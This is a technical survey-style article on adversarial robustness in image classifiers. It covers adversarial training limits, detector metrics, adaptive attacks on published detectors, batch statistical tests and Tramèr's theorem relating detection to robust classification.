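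If the strong input matches the correct label with probability p, and the classifier misclassifies a fraction e of unaltered examples, its robust accuracy can't exceed e · p / (1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This limit applies to every possible classifier, so more training data can't raise it.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that the real images in CIFAR-10, like the inputs in this artificial task, contain faint patterns that predict the label and that an attacker can easily reverse. But the task's strong input is wrong 5% of the time by design, whereas the robust features in a photograph, such as the shape of a horse, may identify the object almost every time. If so, a network that had learned the robust features well enough could ignore the faint patterns with little loss of accuracy.

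Several results suggest that too little data and capacity caused much of the loss in clean accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and others proved that for some simple problems a robust classifier needs far more examples than an accurate one. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training made very small networks give every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. In the experiment with synthetic images, more data raised clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each. If the trade-off between them were the main constraint, one should have risen while the other fell.

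That makes it hard to defend the strong reading of Tsipras's result, in which robustness makes today's accuracy losses unavoidable. But some smaller loss may still be unavoidable, because all the improved networks are still less accurate than the best ordinary ones. The missing experiment is to train large networks with and without adversarial training on the same hundreds of millions of images. If the accuracy gap kept shrinking towards zero, the remaining loss would also be due to limited data and capacity.

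### Changes that the training doesn't cover

Adversarial training protects a network against one set of changes, and the protection weakens outside that set. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with a budget of 8/255, had 49.1% accuracy under attack at that budget but only 28.1% at 12/255 and 12.0% at 16/255. The fall is gradual on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues saw a sharp drop just above the training budget of 0.3.

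Training against attacks in one norm also gives some protection against attacks in another. The same ResNet-18 had 60.0% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, though it had trained only on L-infinity changes. The large ImageNet model from 2024 had 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1 attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports these as improvements of 14.2 and 12.9 points over the previous records.

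Models trained with an L-infinity budget are less able to withstand large changes to a few pixels, because that budget never allows a large change to any pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports an attack that could set 50 of a photograph's roughly 50,000 pixels to any value. XCiT, an adversarially trained ImageNet transformer, withstood it on only 30.5% of the images.

A model can also appear robust under another norm because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues initially reported that their MNIST model had good accuracy against L2 changes of up to 4.5. A later version of their figure, reproduced in Gong's lecture slides *Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, adds an attack that uses no gradients. According to the new caption, PGD "significantly overestimates" the model's L2 robustness, probably because the network had learned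 thresholding filters that mask the gradients.

Gong suggests training on several kinds of attack, but this only extends the list of changes the network is trained to handle. Other changes to an image have no natural norm. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on adversarial examples, helped ResNet-50 models handle structural changes to an image but not colour changes.

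## How detectors work and how they fare against informed attackers

Adversarial training aims to make a classifier label altered images correctly. A detector only has to decide whether to accept an image, so it might work even when the classifier is easy to fool. Most detectors score how adversarial each image looks and reject those that score above a threshold.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

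Suppose five clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five adversarial ones score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 rejects one clean image and catches four adversarial ones, so the false-positive rate is 20% and the detection rate is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers these rates to 0% and 60%. Developers often set the threshold using clean images alone, for example at the score that only 5% of them exceed, because they don't know what future attacks will look like.

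The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

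A detector with a decent AUC can still be useless, because AUC includes performance at thresholds that would reject half of all clean images. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked their own CIFAR-10 detector directly. Under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its AUC was 0.79, but it caught only 39% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and 22% at 1%. Under an attack with an L2 limit of 3, its AUC was 0.65, and it caught 2.7% at a 5% false-positive rate, fewer than rejecting 5% of images at random would catch.

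Accuracy, the share of all images that a detector judges correctly, can mislead too. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and never rejects a clean image has an accuracy of 60%. A detector that catches 90% of attacks but rejects 70% of clean images has the same accuracy, though hardly anyone could use it. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

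### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain as many adversarial images as clean ones, but real traffic probably doesn't. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 95 attacks but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean images, so only about one alarm in 527 is real.

Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% still leaves 9,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could reject only about one clean image in 10,500. Few detector papers test enough clean images to measure a rate that low.

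How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking 50,000 people to upload another photograph is a nuisance, but paying staff to inspect that many images may cost more than the attacks do. The detector is still useful as a first filter because adversarial images are about 19 times as common among the images it rejects as in all traffic.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

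In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested the ten methods described in the first seven papers that proposed detectors, rebuilding the seven methods that had no public code. They ran the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attackers with three levels of knowledge about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows only how the defender trained the detector, and so trains a copy, attacks that, and hopes the resulting images also evade the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and attacks it directly.

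An attacker who knows the detector wants both a wrong label and a low detector score. Carlini and Wagner combined these goals into one objective. They treated the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with an additional class, "adversarial", which it outputs whenever the detector would reject the image. If the combined classifier labels a picture of a pig "airliner", the picture has fooled the original classifier and passed the detector. The attacker can therefore use an existing attack against the combined classifier, as Carlini and Wagner did with their L2 attack.

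The table shows how the ten methods did. The last column compares the average change needed to fool both the classifier and the detector with the change needed to fool an undefended classifier.

| What the method relies on | Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| an additional class for adversarial images | catches 98.5% on MNIST | change 10% larger |
| a separate clean-or-adversarial network | catches 98% on MNIST | change 13% larger |
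| a network that reads the classifier's internal features | catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | change 34% larger |
| pixel patterns that clean images hardly use | works on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | evaded |
| a classifier that sees only the main pixel patterns | not reported | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| the main patterns in internal features | catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | not needed |
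| a comparison of a whole batch with clean images | finds no difference | not needed |
| closeness to training images in internal features | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | change 86% larger on MNIST |
| disagreement when random neurons are switched off | catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | change 80% larger on MNIST, about 5 times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| blurring the image | undoes 80% of attacks on MNIST | change no larger |

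Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attacks that made no attempt to evade them. When the attacks were designed to fool the detectors too, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a substantial difference only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones.

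### A second classifier

The most obvious detector is another neural network, trained on clean and adversarial images. Grosse and others computed adversarial examples against an ordinary classifier, labelled them as a new class, and trained a new classifier on the enlarged dataset. Gong and others left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. Both methods caught nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST.

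The detectors did poorly on CIFAR-10 even against attackers who ignored them. On MNIST, keeping the Grosse detector's parameters secret gave almost no protection. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half, trained one protected classifier on each half, and attacked one of them. The resulting images fooled the other classifier 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same transfer attack needed without the defence.

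In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built a detector network that branches off from a layer of the classifier and takes that layer's features as input instead of the pixels. They trained the classifier as usual, froze it, computed an adversarial version of each of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and trained the detector to tell the originals from the adversarial versions. A branch from the middle of the classifier worked best for detecting FGSM and BIM, and a branch from near the end worked best for DeepFool.

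On a test set of half clean and half adversarial images, the detector was more than 90% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. It also detected some attacks it hadn't trained on. A detector trained on faint changes recognised stronger ones, and a detector trained on BIM recognised FGSM, but the reverse didn't work well in either case. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the detector was at least 85% accurate against every attack except a faint L2 attack, which it couldn't learn to recognise at all. A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack recognised the faint one with 78% accuracy, so the faint attack left a detectable signal that the first detector had failed to learn.

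The Carlini-Wagner attack was much harder to detect than simpler attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the branch detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but the best version they could train on Carlini-Wagner examples caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images. In both cases, the attacker ignored the detector. When the attacker targeted the detector too, the average L2 change needed rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which is less than half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

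Metzen and colleagues had already found this weakness. They modified BIM to optimize a weighted combination of raising the classifier's loss and lowering the detector's estimated probability that the image was adversarial, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step. With 30% or 40% of the weight on the detector, detection fell almost to chance, while the classifier labelled less than 30% of the images correctly. To counter this, they trained the detector against such attacks.

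*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is a recent descendant of the branch detector. A detector that uses a classifier's internal features stops working when the classifier is replaced, because another network represents images differently. GraphRectify takes features from four stages of the classifier, turns each set into 128 numbers, and uses a small graph network to examine how the four sets relate. When the classifier changes, only the layers that feed the graph network need training.

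All the attackers in the main test knew the detector. Each of the four attacks raised the classifier's loss and lowered the detector's score, weighting both equally, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Across three datasets and three changes of classifier, the detector's AUC averaged 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier.

| Attack aimed at classifier and detector | Steps | AUC |
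|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| PGD with a margin loss | 40 | 0.885 |
| a PGD variant with a shrinking step size | 100 | 0.912 |

The order of these results is suspicious. An attack with 100 steps should evade a detector at least as well as an attack with one, and Athalye and colleagues list the opposite pattern among their warning signs of a failed attack. The equal weighting may be the cause. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the label has changed, so a longer attack can improve its total objective by making the classifier more confident in the wrong label, even if the image becomes easier to detect. A real attacker needs only a wrong label and could use the rest of the budget to evade the detector. Some of the FGSM images may also not have fooled the classifier at all, which would make them harder to distinguish from clean images. The AUC against a well-tuned attack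 is probably lower than 0.877.

The detector was 70.8% accurate at its fixed threshold. If half of the test images were clean, its detection rate was only about 42 percentage points higher than its false-positive rate. For example, it could have caught 62% of attacks while rejecting 20% of clean images.

### Statistics of the image

Some detectors don't use the classifier at all. They look for traces that an attack leaves in the pixels.

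Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The early components capture broad shapes, and the last ones hardly appear in natural images. They noticed that adversarial images contained much more of the last components than clean images did, which seemed to be a general sign of tampering.

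Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the blank border around each digit, where pixels are nearly always 0. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist almost entirely of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An ordinary attack slightly changes every pixel, including those in the border, so it stands out in these components. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by not changing the last components.

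Bhagoji and others tried to stop attackers from using the last principal components by training a classifier on only the first few. Carlini and Wagner built 26 such classifiers. The most robust one used 25 components, and fooling it took a change nearly three times as large as fooling the same network with all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. When they restricted a convolutional network's input in the same way, its robustness didn't improve.

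*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea with more statistics, reducing each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a set of normal images. A small model with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then classifies the image as adversarial or normal.

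When the training and test images came from the same attack, the best version was at least 99.5% accurate against FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. When they came from different attacks, accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. Yang and colleagues also tested images altered to make a language model with vision answer forbidden requests. Accuracy on these was 86.8% when the alterations were limited to 16/255 and 98.2% when they were unlimited.

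None of these attackers took the detector into account, so all the results are zero-knowledge results. Even against such attackers, false alarms would far outnumber real ones if attacks were rare. An accuracy of 99.7% on a balanced test, with errors split evenly, means a false-positive rate of 0.3%. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 images, that gives about 3,000 false alarms for 100 real ones. Near-perfect separation by simple statistics also calls for the kind of check that exposed the MNIST borders, because a difference in image processing, such as resizing or compression, between the clean and adversarial images could produce the same result.

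Yang and colleagues offer a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable in their 51 numbers. They take one clean image and its altered version, assume that the two sets of numbers differ enough, and draw a dividing line halfway between them. Such a line exists for any two different points. The proof doesn't show that one line works for all images, and gives no reason why an attacker couldn't keep the 51 numbers close to their original values.

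### Statistics of internal features

The later layers of a classifier respond to the content of an image more than to individual pixels. Several detectors use this by checking whether an image's features look normal for the predicted class.

Feinman and others measured this with a kernel density estimate:

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here t is the predicted class, Xₜ is the set of training images with that label, the sum runs over every image s in that set, and h gives the output of the last hidden layer. A training image with the same features as the input adds 1 to the sum, one at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at distance 2σ adds only 0.02. A low total means few images of the class have features similar to the input's, so the detector rejects any input whose total is below a threshold.

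On CIFAR-10, density-based detection fails even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner found that the nearest adversarial example had a higher density than the original photograph in 80% of cases. On MNIST, the detector caught ordinary attacks, and an attack aimed at the detector had to change images enough for people to begin to notice. But the attacker didn't need the defender's density estimate, because one made from only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, worked just as well.

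Li and Li applied PCA to the features of each convolutional layer and ran a series of simple classifiers on the results. An image had to pass all of them to be accepted. The first classifier caught 80% of L-BFGS examples without rejecting any clean images, but it did only slightly better than chance on Carlini-Wagner examples. The errors accumulated through the series, which ended up rejecting 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

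Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma, Li and others proposed for this purpose in 2018, uses the distances from an image's features to those of its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

The distances r₁ to rₖ run from the nearest neighbour to the farthest. If three neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.4. If they lie at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19. A high value means the neighbours are about equally far away, as happens when data spread out in many directions. Ma and others found higher values around adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported in the same year that LID missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

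The Mahalanobis detector, by Kimin Lee and others, also dates from 2018. It measures the distance from an image's features to the average features μ of the nearest class, and adjusts for how much each feature normally varies:

M(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each one varies and which ones vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a second, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first feature adds 0.25 to M, but the same shift in the second adds 25, because a shift that large almost never occurs naturally there.

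Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested the Mahalanobis detector on an unusual attack, which changes an image until people can't recognise it while the classifier still gives the correct label. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence caught none of these images, while the Mahalanobis detector, with its threshold set for 5% false positives, caught all of them. When the attack also kept the Mahalanobis distance low, it evaded the detector and succeeded as often as before. These changes are large and don't alter the classifier's label, so the result doesn't directly carry over to small changes that cause errors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested small changes by attacking a simplified Mahalanobis detector directly within a budget of 8/255. The simplified detector did substantially worse than the one they proposed, which caught only 39% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% false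 positives.

### Stability under small disturbances

An adversarial image may depend on an exact pattern of changes, in which case disturbing it slightly should bring back the original label. A clean image of a pig should still be classified as a pig after the same disturbance.

Feinman and others disturbed the network instead of the image, using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. They classified each image L times, with different neurons off each time, and measured how much the probabilities Fᵣ(x) varied:

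U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²

If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half of the runs give "pig" a probability of 1 and the other half give "airliner" a probability of 1, U is 0.5. With 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST and rejected less than 1% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples when the attacker ignored the detector, the best result of the ten detectors on that dataset.

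Carlini and Wagner's first direct attack on the detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack included the uncertainty U in its objective, but no single weighting worked throughout the search because U depends on probabilities, which vary too unevenly. Their second attack dropped U and looked for an image that many randomly thinned networks would all give the same wrong label, since such an image automatically has low uncertainty. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

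The average L2 change on CIFAR-10 was then 1.1. Carlini and Wagner point out that people still couldn't see it, and they call this the only defence of the ten that they didn't break completely. The result looks stronger by today's conventions, because 1.1 is more than twice the usual L2 budget of 0.5. However, these attacks aimed at chosen wrong labels, and an untargeted attack would probably need a smaller change. Attackers again needed only limited knowledge. On MNIST, images computed against one network fooled another network, trained on different data, 90% of the time, or 98% of the time with changes 15% larger.

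Other methods alter the image before classification. Li and Li replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. This undid most low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks, and high-confidence ones needed changes three times as large to survive it. The blur offers no protection against an attacker who knows about it and treats it as another layer of the network.

Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, compares the classifier's output probabilities before and after simplifying the image, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of brightness levels. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and the detector takes the highest score over several simplifications. Suppose the classifier gives an adversarial image of a pig 99% for airliner and 1% for pig, then after blurring gives it 15% for airliner, 80% for pig and 5% for cat.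 The differences are 0.84, 0.79 and 0.05, for a score of 1.68 out of a possible 2. A clean image might score 0.03. The method detected fixed attacks at high rates, but He, Wei and others showed in 2017 that an attacker who included the comparison in the attack's objective could evade it with little distortion.

### Testing a batch instead of an image

All the detectors so far judge one image at a time. A batch test checks whether a group of incoming images, taken together, differs from a reference set of clean ones, which is easier. An alarm means that the batch probably contains adversarial images, but it does not identify them.

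The usual measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With k(a, b) for the similarity of two images, x and x′ for two clean images, and y and y′ for two incoming ones, it is:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If the groups come from the same source, images are as similar across groups as within them, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To see how large the MMD could be by chance, a permutation test pools all the images, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD each time. The test raises an alarm at the 5% level if the real value exceeds 95% of the random ones.

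Grosse and others proposed detecting adversarial examples with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. When Carlini and Wagner tried it on their own adversarial examples, it found no difference from clean images with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A later version, SAMMD, compares the classifier's internal features instead of pixels and works much better.

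*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that MMD mostly detects shifts in the average of the features, whereas adversarial images may differ more in how widely their features spread. USAD therefore combines two other measures. Variance discrepancy compares how tightly the features cluster in the two groups. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image 200 times, measures how its features vary together, and compares the results between groups.

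The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that set off an alarm when every image in them was adversarial, with a budget of 4/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, PGD aimed at the classifier | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| USAD, PGD aimed at the classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance discrepancy alone, PGD aimed at it too | 19% | 33% | 61% |
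| USAD, PGD aimed at it too | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

USAD thus held up well against an informed attacker who used PGD, but less well against one who used a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. In the Carlini-Wagner test, Zhou and colleagues compared USAD with PFD, a single-image detector from 2025. PFD caught none of the adversarial images. USAD raised an alarm for 44.8% of batches of 50 adversarial images and missed the rest. USAD's rate counts batches, so it doesn't mean that USAD catches 45 images in a hundred.

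The size of the changes probably explains much of the gap between the two attacks. The Carlini-Wagner changes had an average L2 length of 0.072, while PGD changes at 4/255 can reach 0.87. A batch test that detects strong changes may miss very faint ones, which are enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

An attacker can also dilute the batch by mixing adversarial images with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with images made using PGD at a budget of 8/255. They did not design the images to evade USAD. When 10% of the images were adversarial, USAD raised an alarm for 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 5%, it raised an alarm for 15% and 40%. With 1%, the alarm rate stayed below 9% at every batch size, close to the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, only 0.01% of images were adversarial, which is far too few for this test to detect.

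If the share of adversarial images halves, the test needs about four times as much data to be equally reliable, but larger batches help only up to a point. The effective sample size is nm / (n + m), where n is the size of the clean reference set and m is the size of the batch. With 100 reference images, it is 33 for a batch of 50, 91 for a batch of 1,000, and never more than 100. A defender who wants to detect rare attacks therefore needs a larger reference set as well.

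The permutation test guarantees its false-alarm rate only if clean traffic resembles the reference set. To see what happens when it doesn't, Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs in the same ten classes. The two measures raised false alarms for 7.8% and 9.8% of these batches. The rise was modest, and adversarial batches remained easy to tell apart, but CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles CIFAR-10. A website's uploads could change much more from one season to the next.

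### Do real attackers know the detector?

Designers of detectors can reply, as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017, that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge. A company often has to show users its classifier's answers, but it can keep the detector's output private, which would make the detector harder for an attacker to study than the classifier.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Attackers can often tell when a system has rejected their image, so they still learn one bit from each attempt. Keeping the detector's parameters secret also gave little protection in Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge tests, where images computed against a copy of the detector usually fooled the original. But those attackers knew the type of detector, had similar training data and, where the detector was a separate network, had full access to the classifier. The tests therefore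 provide little evidence about attackers who don't know what kind of detector they face.

The creators of the phishing webpages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied relied on simple tricks like cropping and apparently computed no gradients. This is some evidence that many real attackers are poorly informed. It gives little reason to think that detectors would catch them, because designers trained and tested the detectors mainly on gradient-based attacks, and a cropped logo may show none of the traces the detectors look for.

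An attacker without inside knowledge can also query the system repeatedly, which gives the defender another signal. Stateful detectors store earlier queries and look for long runs of nearly identical images, which label-only attacks like HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack produce. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that neither attack succeeded against its detector. OARS, an attack designed to evade stateful detectors, did succeed, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper counts this as a failure, which it would be for an attacker who has to keep the change invisible, but a spammer might not mind the noise.

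## Whether detection is easier than robust classification

Noticing that an image has been altered seems easier than recognising what it originally showed, much as a reader can see that a word has been blacked out without knowing what it was. *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) acknowledges this intuition but says it hasn't held in practice, because adaptive attacks have broken most detectors.

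In 2022, Tramèr worked out how much easier detection can be. One construction turns a detector that withstands changes up to a certain size into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. The classifier would be extremely slow but would need no extra training data. A similar construction turns a classifier into a detector that withstands changes twice as large.

### A score for systems that can reject

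To compare the two tasks, Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images that meet both of these conditions:

- The system accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly.
- Whatever change the attacker makes within the budget, the system either labels the altered image correctly or rejects it.

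Without the first condition, a system could score 100% by rejecting everything. Suppose a system mislabels 5 of 100 clean images and rejects another 10. For 20 of the remaining 85, an attacker finds an altered version that the system accepts and mislabels. Its robust accuracy with detection is 65%. For a system that never rejects anything, the measure equals ordinary robust accuracy.

The measure favors detectors in one respect, because it always counts rejecting an altered image as a success, even if the change was harmless or the attacker wanted the rejection.

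### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a system with a detector withstands changes up to a distance ε. Tramèr builds a classifier for changes up to ε/2 as follows:

1. Run the system on the submitted image. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the submitted one for an image that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
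3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image x that meets both conditions above, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is well within the distance that the system withstands. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to have something to find, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different accepted image, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from x:

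d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since x′ is within ε of x and the system accepts it, its label must be correct too. The new classifier therefore succeeds at ε/2 on every image on which the original system succeeded at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the original system's, because step 1 keeps every label the system gives.

In a toy example, all images are points on a line, with a photograph of a pig at 0 and one of an airliner at 10. The system labels everything below 1 "pig" and everything from 9 upwards "airliner", and it rejects the rest. It withstands changes of up to 8, because an attacker who moves the pig to 8 only gets a rejection. If an attacker moves the pig to 4, the new classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted images in that range are below 1, so it answers "pig".

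Because of this construction, some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. In the artificial task of Tsipras and others, no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy against changes of 2η. A detector with 99% clean accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% against changes of 4η, since it would otherwise yield a classifier that breaks the limit. (Tramèr's paper halves the budget at this point instead of doubling it, which doesn't follow from the theorem.)

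### Turning a classifier into a detector

The opposite direction starts with a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. The new detector runs this classifier on the submitted image, then searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the submitted image. Otherwise it returns the label.

If the classifier labels a clean image x correctly under every change up to ε/2, the detector accepts x, because the search finds no other label. Now suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε, to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. Then everything within ε/2 of x̂ must have that wrong label. But the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it would need both the correct label and the wrong one, which means no such attack can exist.

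In the toy example, a classifier that labels inputs below 5 "pig" and inputs from 5 upwards "airliner" withstands changes of up to 4. The detector built from it rejects every input from 1 up to 9, which makes it the same system as before.

This construction lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean image that lies too close to a boundary. For example, the vision transformer with one of the best CIFAR-10 results so far has a clean accuracy of 95.8% and a robust accuracy of 75.0% at 8/255. The construction would turn it into a slow detector whose robust accuracy with detection is 75% at 16/255, but whose clean accuracy is also only 75%. The detector would reject the 20.8% of clean images that the transformer labels correctly but not robustly, and perhaps some of the 4.2% that it mislabels, giving a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%.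 The true rate could be higher, since AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples that an exhaustive search would find.

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) showed a similar tradeoff for problems with two classes. A classifier that may abstain can gain robustness only by doing worse on unaltered inputs, no matter how its designer chooses which inputs to reject.

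### The same factor of two in error-correcting codes

Tramèr points out that the same relationship holds in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If interference turns 000 into 011, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because 011 isn't a valid message. But correcting it to the nearest valid message gives 111, which is wrong. The code can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one, as when 010 is corrected to 000.

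In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. To detect errors, valid messages have to be far enough apart that the errors can't turn one into another. The receiver can then correct any message that has moved less than halfway to another valid one. In the analogy to image classifiers, clean images are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the errors.

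### What the factor of two is worth

A factor of two can make a large difference at a fixed budget. The small ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues trained adversarially was 68.9% accurate under attack at 4/255 and 49.1% accurate at 8/255. If those figures are close to the true values, a slow detector built from this network would have a robust accuracy with detection of about 69% at 8/255, which is 20 points more than the network alone. Clean accuracy would fall from the network's 84.6% to about 69% with the detector.

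A detector with a smaller search radius rejects fewer clean images. If it searches within a distance r < ε/2, it accepts every clean image that the classifier labels robustly up to r. An argument like the one with the midpoint shows that it withstands changes up to ε on images that the classifier labels robustly up to ε − r. With a budget of 8/255 and a search radius of 2/255, the ResNet-18 detector would keep a clean accuracy of about 78%, but the network would have to withstand changes of 6/255 instead of 4/255.

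Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tried this with a fast approximation. They used PGD to search within 2/255 of each submitted image and rejected the image if PGD found another label. Without rejection, their adversarially trained ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of 44.8% on CIFAR-10. With rejection, and under attacks that take it into account, robust accuracy was 63.4% in their main comparison but 45.8% for the same kind of model in a separate test of different attack losses. The benefit of rejection was therefore either large or almost nothing, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the separate test, robust accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, so a standard attack can greatly overstate the benefit.

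### Fourteen detectors and what their results imply

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check published results. In 2022, researchers would have doubted a claim of a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, because the best comparable model reached about 79%. They would have been less suspicious of a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, although by the theorem it implies the same classifier.

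Most detector papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from the figures they do report:

robust error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error

On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4, the nearest-neighbour detector of Raghuram and others had a false-positive rate of 20%, a false-negative rate (the share of adversarial images it missed) of 19% and a clean error of 5%. These add up to 44%, but the true error may be lower because the sum counts an image twice if the system fails on it in two ways. The detector's robust accuracy with detection would therefore be at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10% at an L2 budget of 2.

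He applied this check to 14 detectors, some of which are shown in the table. One of them, by Miller and others, had an estimated robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Detector's estimated score | Best classifier at half the budget |
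|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and others (local intrinsic dimensionality) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and others | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and others | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and others (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
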